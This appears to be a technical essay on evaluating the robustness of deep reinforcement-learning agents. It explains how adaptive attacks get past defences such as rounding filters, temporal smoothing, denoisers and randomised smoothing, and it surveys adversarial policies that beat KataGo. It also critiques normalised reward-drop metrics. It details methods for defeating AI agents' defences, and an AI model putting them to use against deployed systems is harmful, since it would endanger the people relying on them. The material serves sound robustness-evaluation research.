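Testing a defended agent against thousands of attack settings can still overestimate its robustness if none of the attacks accounts for the defence. Many defences leave the trained policy $\pi$ unchanged and put a filter $f$ in front of it, so the agent acts on $\pi(f(\hat s))$. An attack fixed in advance searches for an observation $\hat s$ that would make the unfiltered policy $\pi(\hat s)$ perform badly. The filter may neutralise that observation but let through another harmful one within the same budget. An adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs or retrains for the defended agent, searches for the observations that get through.

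The agent under test is now the policy and the filter together, so its worst-case return also depends on attacks that exploit the filter. An attack fixed in advance may give only a very loose upper bound on that return.

### How a defence can stop an attack and keep the weakness

Some defences hide the gradient that the attack follows. Suppose a filter rounds each sensor reading to the nearest 0.1. Readings of 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so the gradient through the filter is zero and PGD has nothing to follow. But with a budget of 0.05, the attacker can raise 0.43 to 0.46, which the filter rounds to 0.5. This changes the policy's input by 0.1, twice the budget. At this reading, the filter makes the agent easier to harm while making it look robust. An adaptive attack applies the rounding when it computes the agent's action but ignores it when it computes the gradient. It can also skip gradients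 altogether and try many small random changes.

Rounding is one example of what the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls shattered gradients. Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs an observation through a network many times in a row. Gradient masking can also occur without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found it in ordinary image classifiers trained on voting data, whose gradients rounded to zero, much as a DQN agent's gradients can under cross-entropy.

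If black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, that is a strong sign of gradient masking, according to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), because extra access should never make an attacker weaker. Researchers often check for five such signs, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that these do not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients.

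Randomness has a similar effect. If the defence adds fresh noise to every observation, the gradient changes with each draw, and an attack that uses one draw may step in the wrong direction. An adaptive attack averages the gradient over many draws. Suppose one component of the gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the correct sign only about 54 per cent of the time. Averaging 100 draws gives the correct sign about 84 per cent of the time, and averaging 400 raises this to about 98 per cent but takes 400 times as much computation as a single draw.

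A smooth filter, such as a neural network trained to remove perturbations, needs neither trick. The attacker can differentiate through it with the chain rule:

$$\nabla_{\hat s}\,L\big(f(\hat s)\big)=J_f(\hat s)^{\top}\,\nabla_x L(x)\Big|_{x=f(\hat s)},$$

where $J_f$ is the matrix of derivatives of the filter's outputs with respect to its inputs. A fixed attack leaves out $J_f$ and also computes the policy's gradient at $\hat s$, although the policy acts on $f(\hat s)$.

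Memory is harder to deal with, because the damage from one perturbation then depends on earlier ones. Take a filter that gives the policy the average of the last three observations. If the attacker adds $\delta_t$ at step $t$, the policy's input changes by

$$\tfrac13\,(\delta_t+\delta_{t-1}+\delta_{t-2}).$$

With a budget of 0.05, perturbations that alternate between $+0.05$ and $-0.05$ change the policy's input by only 0.017 after averaging, while three perturbations of $+0.05$ in a row change it by the full 0.05. The averaging filter therefore slows the attacker's changes to the input but doesn't reduce their maximum size. An attacker who knows about the filter can perturb in the same direction for several steps. To plan these sequences, the attacker can train an adversary with the filter in place and include the filter's stored observations in the adversary's state. The attacker also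 needs to search again for training settings, because Andam and colleagues found that settings that produce a strong attack on one defence rarely do so on another.

### The precedent in image classification

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examines nine recent image-classifier defences whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. It reports that seven relied on hidden gradients, and describes an attack technique for each way of hiding them.

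Adaptive attacks then became standard, but developers often ran weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences from leading conferences, although the developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy worked on all 13. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. If they are right, trying more settings in an automatic search such as WMAttack can't replace that analysis.

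### RoAd-RL's case for temporal smoothing

RoAd-RL, the benchmark that Mohan and colleagues published in June 2026, covers 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, drawn from six agents, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence conditions (including no defence). The published results include 108 pairings of a real attack with a real defence.

The benchmark's attacks all compute their gradients as if the agent had no defence. In the software, an attack receives the observation, the policy, the budget, the step number and a random seed, but not the defence or its stored observations. It returns an altered observation, which the software passes through the defence and on to the policy. Mohan and colleagues chose this design so that users could combine any attack with any defence. It makes the benchmark easy to extend, but it means that every score for a defended agent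 comes from an attack fixed in advance.

They conclude that temporal smoothing, the three-step average described above, consistently performs well. The table shows the return with and without smoothing, averaged over budgets and divided by the clean return. JSMA changes only the few most influential components of the observation, and the PGD attack is the one whose small steps limit how far it can change the observation.

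| Agent | FGSM: none | Smoothing | PGD: none | Smoothing | JSMA: none | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.920 | 0.885 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.837 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 1.001 | 0.993 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 0.541 | 1.004 | 0.530 | 1.003 | 0.547 |

The only large gain is for the SAC agent on LunarLander under PGD. On Highway, the attacks alone did not harm the SAC agent, but smoothing cut its return by almost half. Across all 18 agent-attack pairings, including two PPO agents that the table omits, smoothing raised the score in six, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in nine. The claim that smoothing helps "consistently" is therefore too strong, even for these fixed attacks.

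The formula above implies that averaging preserves a perturbation that stays the same from step to step and mostly cancels one that keeps changing direction. Mohan and colleagues suggest the opposite, that averaging suppresses perturbations that are correlated over time. If smoothing removed much of PGD's effect, it was probably because PGD's perturbations varied between steps. An attacker who knew about the filter could avoid this variation.

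The result for SAC on LunarLander therefore supports only the claim that smoothing reduces the damage from PGD perturbations computed one observation at a time against the undefended policy. It does not show that smoothing raises the worst-case return. To test that, an evaluator could wrap the filter and the policy together and attack them as a single policy. The wrapper would need to keep a copy of the last two observations and prevent the attack's trial observations from overwriting it.

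The benchmark's negative findings are more reliable. Feature squeezing, which rounds each component to one of 16 levels, lowered the LunarLander DQN agent's score under FGSM from 0.793 to 0.547. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered it to −2.018. An adaptive attacker could only lower these scores further, so the agents are fragile with those defences.

### A filter that met an adaptive attack

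Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, tested their filter against attackers who knew about it. The filter has two neural networks with memory, a detector and a denoiser. The detector reconstructs the recent observations and raises an alarm if the latest one differs too much from its reconstruction. The denoiser then estimates the true observation, and the agent acts on that estimate. If there is no alarm, the agent acts on the observation as received.

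The filter helped a great deal against attacks that did not take it into account. On Hopper, an ordinary PPO agent attacked by an SA-RL adversary had a return of 247 without the filter and 3,068 with it.

For the adaptive test, Xiong and colleagues replaced $\pi(\hat s)$ in the attack's loss with the policy applied to the denoiser's output, and added a term that rewards the attacker for evading the detector. They also retrained the SA-RL adversary with the filter in place. Across ten agents and four attacks, the largest drop in return relative to the original attacks was 28 per cent, for an agent on Ant.

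But the return rose under the adaptive attack in 23 of the 40 comparisons, by as much as 63 per cent on Hopper. Knowing the defence can't weaken the best attack available, because the attacker can still use the old one. So unless the rises are due to chance, the adaptive attack's search must have missed a stronger attack. Xiong and colleagues attribute the rises to the randomness in both networks and to the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector at once.

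The attack's loss may also be flawed. If the attack avoids triggering the detector, the agent acts on the raw observation without using the denoiser. The loss, as the paper's main text describes it, therefore rewards the attacker for avoiding the denoiser and exploiting it at the same time. A better test would run two attacks, one that stays below the detection threshold and targets the policy directly, and one that allows detection and targets the policy through the denoiser. The filter may well be useful, but these adaptive results are weak evidence that it is.

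### Smoothed agents

Randomised smoothing adds noise on purpose in order to obtain a certificate. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, applied it to DQN agents. At each step, their agent, S-DQN, makes many noisy copies of the observation, passes each through a denoiser and lets the network choose an action for each copy. It then takes the action with the most votes. In symbols, the vote share of action $a$ is

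$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[\mathbf 1\big\{a=\arg\max_{a'}Q(D(s+\delta),a')\big\}\Big],$$

where $D$ is the denoiser and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the network chooses $a$ and 0 otherwise.

Earlier researchers had tested smoothed DQN agents with ordinary PGD. Sun, Gao and Weng found this attack ineffective and wrote a version for smoothed agents, S-PGD. It adds noise of the same size as the defence's before computing the gradient, differentiates through the denoiser, and changes the observation to make a different action win the vote. They changed PA-AD's search for each observation in the same way to make S-PA-AD. The table gives S-DQN's returns at a budget of 0.05, about 13 brightness levels.

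| Game | Clean | PGD | S-PGD | PA-AD | S-PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| Road Runner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average over the three games, PGD removed 23.6 per cent of the return and S-PGD removed 61.8 per cent. On Freeway, an evaluator who relied on PGD would have overestimated the worst-case return by at least 25 of the agent's 34 points. The two versions of PA-AD differed much less, removing 48.1 and 55.4 per cent. PA-AD learns from the agent's rewards which actions to target, and this may make up for some of what its gradient step ignores.

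These figures cover one new kind of agent, so they don't show how far the published scores of older smoothed agents were too high. Smoothing still has value. On Freeway, at a budget of 0.01, S-DQN scored 33.0 under the adaptive attack, S-PGD, while an ordinary DQN agent scored zero under PGD. S-DQN's protection weakened at larger budgets, with its return under S-PGD falling to 28.0 at 0.03, 20.4 at 0.04 and 6.6 at 0.05.

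The certificate does not cover attacks at these budgets. On Freeway, Sun, Gao and Weng certify a return of 28 if the overall length of the change to each observation is at most 0.005. Changing every pixel of a single 84 by 84 frame by 0.05 gives an overall length of 4.2, which is 840 times the certified limit.

For smoothed PPO agents, taking the noise into account made no significant difference. In six of eight comparisons on Walker2d and Hopper, the smoothing-aware attack left the agent with a slightly higher return than the ordinary attack did (for example, 1,224 against 1,077 under PA-AD on Walker2d). Sun, Gao and Weng note that PPO agents tolerate noise better than DQN agents do, so the attack may have less to correct for.

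### Opponents in games

The same pattern appears when the attacker is another player who can't alter the agent's observations directly. Because this threat model is different, the win rates below are not comparable with the returns above. The attackers in these studies learn by playing against the agent and do not use its gradients, so hidden gradients can't explain the pattern here.

*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes contests between simulated humanoids, such as a runner who must get past a blocker. Gleave and his colleagues froze a trained victim and trained an adversary against it, using less than 3 per cent of the time steps used to train the victim. In two of the three games, the adversary won without standing up or touching the victim. It lay in positions that made the victim's policy choose bad actions.

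The researchers then retrained one victim for 20 million time steps, with half of the episodes against the adversary and half against a normal opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), the paper on these experiments, reports that the adversary's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10. But a new adversary trained against the retrained victim won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new adversary had to trip the victim up, which Gleave takes as a sign that the victim had become meaningfully more robust. Its behaviour may have become more robust, but its win rate against the best known adversary had not improved.

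Go is a harder test because the victims play far better than any human. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and more visits usually make it harder to beat.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first trained an adversary that won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, by tricking it into ending the game too early. They then added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and that adversary lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the attack on the defended program, they obtained a new adversary that lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. This adversary won 95.7 per cent of games against the defended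 program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from such ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which an adversary and a victim took turns adapting to each other. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer. The table gives the share of games the adversaries won.

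| Defended program | Earlier adversary | Newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing (Wang and colleagues) | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 (Wang and colleagues) | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| The same, December 2023 (Tseng and colleagues) | – | 91% at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 |
| The same, May 2024 (Tseng and colleagues) | – | 56% at 65,536 visits |
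| Nine rounds of training (Tseng and colleagues) | a few per cent | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer (Tseng and colleagues) | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Where a cell has two figures, they come from different adversaries. Most of the new adversaries still win by capturing a ring, with slightly different shapes inside or around it. Humans handle these variations easily, but the defended programs had learned to resist only particular rings. The exception is the adversary that won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. It exploits a rule against repeating board positions and does less well against deeper search.

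New attacks also took much less compute than the defences. Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning the old adversary against KataGo's adversarially trained network raised the adversary's win rate from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent of the defence's compute. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games after the nine rounds used less than 5 per cent of its victim's compute, but it won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, even after further training. The defence had increased the compute this line of attack needed, though another adversary still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits.

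*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a later study of a card game, suggests that ordinary matches hide such differences too. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The experiment ran this training only once per defence, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

### When attackers cannot adapt

Defenders can reply that many real attackers will never run an adaptive attack. An attacker may have no copy of the agent to practise on, may get only one attempt, or may reuse published code. A filter that stops known attacks is useful against such attackers, and a test with fixed attacks measures that usefulness directly. A defence that multiplies the effort needed for a new attack may also be enough if the attacker has little to gain.

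The reply is sound if the developers state the restriction as part of the threat model. The evidence can support the claim that "this agent keeps 75 per cent of its return under PGD computed without knowledge of the filter". "This agent is robust to perturbations of up to 0.05" also covers adaptive attackers, so it needs a different test.

Defenders also need evidence for the restriction, because attackers may need less access than defenders expect. The Go adversary that Wang and colleagues trained only against KataGo won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, with no further training. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring strategy from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer.

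Fixed attacks are also easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding a new one. Over their nine rounds of training, the search for attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence. They see some hope in this, since training on enough attacks might eventually produce a robust program. But a high score against an attack the developers already knew about gives an evaluator little evidence that the program will withstand the next one.

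## What a normalised reward drop does and does not show

An evaluator who searches for strong attacks gets an attacked return for each task, but tasks score in different units. When Sun and colleagues ran the one-step attack from 2017, their Pong agent lost 31 points and their Road Runner agent lost 29,266. The average loss is about 14,650, and it would be only 16 lower if the attack had done nothing in Pong. Yet the Pong agent lost about three-quarters of the points it could lose, while the Road Runner agent lost less than two-thirds.

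Evaluators divide each drop in reward by a reference quantity so they can compare or average results across tasks. The choice of that quantity can determine whether an agent looks fragile or robust.

### Three ways to normalise

Let $J_c$ be the clean return and $J_a$ the attacked return. Guo and colleagues define the normalised reward drop in WMAttack as

$$D=\frac{J_c-J_a}{|J_c|+1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when the clean return is zero.

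Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, measured how much Atari agents lose when the screen is slightly blurred, rotated or shifted, as well as under a conventional computed attack. Korkmaz's measure, called impact, divides by the largest loss that the game allows:

$$I=\frac{J_c-J_a}{J_c-m},$$

where $m$ is the game's fixed minimum score.

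The third measure covers several perturbation budgets at once. In RoAd-RL, Mohan and colleagues attack an agent at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, plot the return against the budget, and divide the area under this curve by the area under a flat line at the clean return:

$$A=\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}J_c}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}J_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon .$$

| Measure | No damage | More damage | Range |
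|---|---|---|---|
| Drop $D$ (Guo and colleagues) | 0 | Higher | Below 1 if returns can't be negative; otherwise the maximum depends on the task and the clean return |
| Impact $I$ (Korkmaz) | 0 | Higher | At most 1, which means the lowest possible score |
| Area $A$ (Mohan and colleagues) | 1 | Lower, if the clean return is positive | No fixed limits; negative if the average return is negative |

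If an attack raises the return, the first two measures are negative and the third is above 1. The return under attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, so the drop and the impact are lower bounds on the worst-case loss.

Korkmaz's measure has the clearest scale, but a game's minimum score is not always a good marker of failure. In Time Pilot, a slight change of perspective reduced the agent's score to 3,550, an impact of 0.62. Korkmaz's scores and impacts for this game imply a clean score of about 9,440. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper that introduced DreamerV3, reports a score of 3,568 for an agent that acts at random. If both papers set up the game the same way, the attacked agent played no better than chance, even though an impact of 0.62 suggests that it kept more than a third of its ability.

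Korkmaz lists the attacked scores beside the impacts, so readers can check them. In Time Pilot, the agent scored 3,560 points with a shifted screen, for an impact of 0.623, and 3,150 points with a rotated screen, for an impact of 0.581. The lower score should have the higher impact (about 0.67), so one of the two rotation figures is probably a misprint, which readers could not have noticed from the impacts alone.

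The area measure can hide a collapse at large budgets. Joining the five points with straight lines gives the return at the largest budget only 25 per cent of the weight. An agent that keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and loses all of it at 0.05 therefore scores 0.75, slightly better than the 0.73 scored by an agent that keeps 72 per cent of its return at every budget above zero.

For example, Mohan and colleagues trained a PPO agent on LunarLander. They report that small perturbations sometimes raised its return and larger ones made it collapse, yet its area was 1.28 under FGSM and 1.43 under PGD. They warn against interpreting these values as robustness. Under one combination of attack and defence, the same agent had an area of −16.7. Its best average return over 200 training episodes was 122.5. If its clean return in the benchmark had been that high, an area of −16.7 would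 mean an average return of about −2,050. Mohan and colleagues describe the agent as close to a random baseline, so they more likely divided by a clean return near zero. If the clean return were negative, a value above 1 would mean that the attack had lowered the return.

### Pong, Boxing, Private Eye and Freeway

In most Atari games the score can't fall below zero, and a drop close to 1 means that the agent lost nearly everything. In Pong, scores run from −21 to 21. For an agent with a clean return of zero or more, the largest possible drop is

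$$D_{\max}=\frac{J_c+21}{J_c+1},$$

which is 1.91 for a perfect agent and 1.97 for one with a clean return of 19.6.

WMAttack's drop on Pong was 1.971. Guo and colleagues do not list clean or attacked returns, but the drops for the four attack families (1.854, 1.942, 1.961 and 1.971) suggest what they were. A clean return of 19.6 reproduces all four drops if the attacked returns were −18.6, −20.4, −20.8 and −21. With Korkmaz's denominator, the drop of 1.971 would then be an impact of exactly 1, because the agent would have lost every point.

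This reconstruction depends on having four related figures. A single drop of 1.971 could describe very different results:

| Clean return in Pong | Attacked return | Drop | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 | −21.0 | 1.971 | 1.00 |
| 10.0 | −11.7 | 1.971 | 0.70 |
| 0.0 | −2.0 | 1.971 | 0.09 |
| −4.0 | −13.9 | 1.971 | 0.58 |

In the third row, the attack lowers an average player's score by two points. The normalised drop is as large as in the first row, where the attack turns a near-perfect player into one that never scores.

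Similar drops in different games can mean different things. WMAttack's drop was 0.973 on Boxing and 0.974 on Bank Heist. Bank Heist scores can't be negative, so that agent lost almost all the reward it could lose. A Boxing score is the agent's points minus its opponent's and can go as low as −100. For any positive clean return up to the maximum of 100, Boxing's drop puts the attacked return between −1 and 2. The attack turned a winning agent into one that roughly draws, which is at most about half the damage the game allows.

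The largest drop in the Atari results is 7.146, on Private Eye. The formula can exceed 1 only if the attacked return is below −1, so the score under attack must have been negative. How negative depends on the clean return. If the clean return was 100, the attacked return was about −620. If it was 3,238, DreamerV3's published score after 400,000 environment steps, the attacked return was about −19,900. Another attack family, FAB, had a drop of −3.286 on the same game. If the clean return was positive, the agent scored more than four times as much under FAB as it did without an attack. Such large changes in both directions would be less surprising if the clean return was small.

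On Freeway, a game in which a chicken must cross a busy road, the normalised reward drop was 0.000 under all four attack families, even though the attack that WMAttack selected changed 52 per cent of the agent's actions. The agent may have been robust enough to keep its score despite these changes, or it may never have crossed the road even without an attack, and so had no points to lose.

The second reading is much more likely. DreamerV3's published score on Freeway is 34 after 200 million frames but zero after 400,000 steps, so a DreamerV3 agent can fail completely at this game. If the clean return had been 34, the drop would round to 0.000 only if the clean and attacked averages agreed to within 0.02 points under all four families. If the clean return was zero, any attack that didn't raise the agent's score would produce this result. Guo and colleagues would need to publish the clean return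 to settle the question.

The same pattern appears in the DeepMind Control Suite's pendulum swing-up task, in which the agent must swing a pole upright. The drop was 0.000 under all five attack families, although the selected attack changed 46 per cent of the actions. DreamerV3's published score from camera images is 744. An agent at that level would show no drop only if its average return stayed within 0.4 points of its unattacked level under every family, so this agent had probably not learned the task either.

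When the clean return and the minimum return are both zero, Korkmaz's formula divides zero by zero, and the error makes it clear to the evaluator that the test is meaningless. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents the error but gives a drop of zero, so an agent that failed even without an attack appears perfectly robust.

### Averaging over 26 games

Private Eye alone contributes 0.275 to WMAttack's mean drop of 1.034 on Atari.

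A mean over tasks is sensitive to outliers like this one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem for clean scores and compared several summaries, including the median and the interquartile mean, which Andam and colleagues applied to episodes. The table applies these summaries to the drops that each search found. The first row comes from Guo and colleagues, and the others are calculated from their per-game figures. The interquartile mean leaves out the six lowest and six highest games for each search.

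| Summary of the drops on 26 Atari games | WMAttack | Claudini-style | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, as published | 1.034 | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Mean without Private Eye | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Mean without Private Eye and Pong | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Median | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

WMAttack leads in every summary, and its drop is always about twice that of the Claudini-style search. The absolute figures are less stable. Without Private Eye, the gap between the two searches shrinks from 0.54 to 0.37, so that one game accounts for about a third of it, and the Claudini-style search's small lead over random search almost disappears. Guo and colleagues write that their gains are consistent across environments and do not come from a few outliers, which is true of the ranking but not of the size of the published averages.

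The published means also make the Atari agents look more fragile than the Control Suite agents (1.034 against 0.682), although the median drop is 0.81 for both. Returns in the Control Suite can't be negative, so no task there can have a drop above 1.

The median can also mislead. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an algorithm can score zero on nearly half of the tasks without affecting its median. Similarly, suppose 14 of 26 agents have a drop of 0.1 and the other 12 fail completely, with a drop of 1. The median drop is 0.1, while the mean is 0.52 and the interquartile mean is 0.49. If only six agents fail completely and the rest have a drop of 0.1, the interquartile mean is also 0.1, because it discards the six largest drops.

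Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend a performance profile, which keeps the whole distribution. With $M$ tasks and drops $D_1,\dots,D_M$, the profile gives the share of tasks with a drop above each threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\{D_m>\tau\}.$$

Four points on the profiles for the Atari results, again by arithmetic from the per-game drops, are:

| Games with a drop above | WMAttack | Claudini-style | Random |
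|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 of 26 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

WMAttack's profile is at or above both others at every threshold, a relation that *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) calls stochastic dominance. This dominance is better evidence for WMAttack than the mean, since no single game can produce it. The other two profiles cross, because the Claudini-style search has more games above 0.5 but random search has more above 0.75. Which is stronger depends on how much damage the evaluator cares about.

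None of these summaries includes the uncertainty from training. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that medians from a handful of runs varied widely. The published medians had probably ranked two of the algorithms in the wrong order. Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the runs within each task and recomputes the summary. The bootstrap needs several separately trained agents per game. WMAttack's results give one drop per game, so an evaluator can use them to describe the agents that Guo and colleagues attacked, but not to estimate how much the drops would differ for another set of DreamerV3 agents.

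### Whether the cost of an attack belongs in the score

WMAttack selects attacks by a utility score that combines reward drop with action flips, running time and variation between episodes. The drop reported for a game can therefore be smaller than the largest drop found during the search.

Up'n Down, a driving game, is the clearest case. The reported attack, from the APGD family, had a drop of 0.709 and a utility of 0.196. PhysCond-WMA, the family aimed at world models, had a drop of 0.890 but a utility of 0.084. If the clean return was large, as is usual in this game, the agent kept about 29 per cent of it under the reported attack and 11 per cent under the stronger one. Penalties must have lowered the stronger attack's utility by about 0.29 more, net of any difference in action flips. If all of this difference came from running time, the stronger attack took about seven times as long.

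Taking the largest drop among the families in each game raises the mean only slightly, from 1.034 to 1.07, and the median from 0.81 to 0.84. But the figures for some games change noticeably, including Up'n Down, Ms. Pac-Man (0.697 to 0.837) and Hero (0.643 to 0.772), and these individual figures matter to someone who wants to know how fragile a particular agent is.

It makes sense to consider an attack's running time. A search has limited time, so an attack that runs seven times as long leaves less for other attempts. A real attacker may also have only a fraction of a second to alter each frame. Guo and colleagues set out to find strong attacks efficiently, and the utility is a reasonable way to compare searches on that goal.

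However, the utility is a seriously flawed measure of an agent's robustness because it depends on the evaluator's hardware. With natural logarithms, running the same long attack on a computer ten times as fast raises the utility by 0.15 × ln 10, or about 0.35, even though the agent and its return stay the same. For comparison, WMAttack's average utility on Atari is only 0.59 higher than that of random search.

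Utility also makes slow agents look robust. WMAttack caused similar average normalised reward drops on DreamerV2, DreamerV3's predecessor (0.539), and IRIS (0.550). But evaluations averaged 830 minutes on IRIS and 243 on DreamerV2, so average utility was lower for IRIS, at −0.214 compared with −0.021. Ranking the agents by utility would make IRIS look more robust, even though it lost slightly more of its return.

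Computation time should therefore limit the search but not enter the score. A utility that combines return with computation time is not a bound on the worst-case return, and readers can't recover the return from it. An evaluator can instead set a limit in advance, such as 24 hours of search per agent or a requirement that each perturbation be ready before the next frame, and then report the lowest return that any attack reached within it. A limit on the time per frame is part of the threat model, and readers can judge whether it is realistic.

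The penalty for variation has a smaller effect, but it lowers the score of erratic attacks, which is the wrong direction for a safety test. Suppose an attack reduces the return to zero in half of the episodes and does nothing in the other half. The standard deviation is then half of the clean return, and the attack's utility is 0.025 lower than that of an attack that removes exactly half of the return every time. Both attacks do the same average damage, but the erratic one is arguably more alarming when it means a robot falls over in half of its runs.

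### How a low clean return can look like robustness

Dividing by an agent's own clean return favours agents that had little return to lose. In Andam and colleagues' results on HalfCheetah, the Radial agent had a clean return of 4,054 and a lowest attacked return of 4,028. The Advis agent's returns were 4,781 and 4,111. Their normalised drops are 0.006 and 0.140, so Radial looks more than 20 times as robust. Yet Advis's lowest attacked return was 83 points higher than Radial's, and its clean return was 727 points higher. Someone choosing between these two agents would have reason to prefer Radial only if a small change in performance mattered more than the performance itself.

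A developer could reduce the drop by making an agent worse, for example by stopping its training early. Where scores can be negative, the measure can instead make weaker agents look less robust. A Pong agent with a clean return of zero can have a drop of up to 21, while a perfect agent's drop can't exceed 1.91.

The choice of clean return also matters when evaluating defences. Mohan and colleagues divide by the clean return of the undefended agent, so their measure includes any harm the defence itself does. In the Highway simulation, for example, temporal smoothing nearly halved the SAC agent's score, although the attacks alone did no harm. Dividing by the smoothed agent's own clean return would probably have given scores close to 1 and made the smoothing look like complete protection.

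An agent can also be robust to observation attacks simply because it ignores its observations. The Highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks, both without a defence and with each of the six listed defences, including ones that badly distorted the SAC agent's observations. It probably took the same actions whatever it observed, in which case no change to its observations could lower its return. Its best average return in training was 28.1, higher than the DQN agent's 19.1 on the same simulation, so it was apparently not a failed agent like the one on Freeway. Both agents have perfect normalised scores, so readers need the clean returns to distinguish them.

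A better approach is to put clean and attacked returns on a scale that doesn't depend on the agent under test. Agarwal and colleagues describe the usual one for Atari, which sets a random agent's score $R$ to 0 and an average human's score $H$ to 1:

$$z=\frac{J-R}{H-R}.$$

On a scale where the random score in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* is 0 and the human score is 1, Korkmaz's Time Pilot agent scores 3.5 without an attack and about zero under the change of perspective. The two numbers show how good the agent was and how much of its skill remained under the attack. An agent that never learned Freeway would score zero with or without an attack. Simulated robots have no human score, so a well-trained reference agent could set the upper point of the scale.

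The upper reference point still affects averages over games. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports scores relative to both a human gamer and the human world record. DreamerV3's mean score over the full Atari suite is 3,381 per cent of the gamer's level but 74 per cent of the record, and its median is 830 per cent of the gamer's level. If losses were averaged on the gamer scale, a game in which the agent far exceeds the gamer would dominate the result, much as Private Eye dominates WMAttack's mean.

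Readers need the raw figures whichever scale a paper uses. With the clean return, the attacked return and the number of episodes for each task, they can calculate any of these measures, spot an agent that never learned the task, and check for misprints. They also need the perturbation budget, because they can't tell from the drop alone how much the attacker was allowed to change. WMAttack's selected Atari attacks use budgets from 8/255 to 26/255, so the mean drop of 1.034 does not describe the damage at any one budget. The drop was 0.903 on Kung-Fu Master at 26/255 and 0.519 on Assault at 8/255. The Kung-Fu Master agent may be more fragile, or the attacker may have done more damage because it had more than three times the budget.

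## Why attack strength is hard to compare between Atari and continuous control

Listing the perturbation budget beside each drop in return helps readers compare attacks only if the budgets share a unit. Atari budgets do, because every pixel uses the same black-to-white scale. A budget for a simulated robot limits changes to something other than pixel brightness, and no fixed factor converts between the two.

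### What a budget limits

An Atari budget of 1/255 is one brightness level on a fixed scale. A MuJoCo budget of 0.05 applies to normalised readings, so it usually means 0.05 standard deviations, and the change it allows in the original reading depends on how much that reading normally varies.

| Input | Source | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Atari pixels | Zhang and colleagues (DQN) | 1/255, or 0.0039 |
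| Atari pixels | Sun and colleagues (DQN and A2C) | 0.0002 to 0.005 |
| Atari pixels | Guo and colleagues (DreamerV3) | 8/255 to 26/255, or 0.031 to 0.102 |
| Robot readings | Sun and colleagues (PPO) | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Robot readings | Zhang and colleagues (DDPG) | 0.05 to 1.5 |
| Camera images of robots | Guo and colleagues (DreamerV3) | 10/255, or 0.039 |

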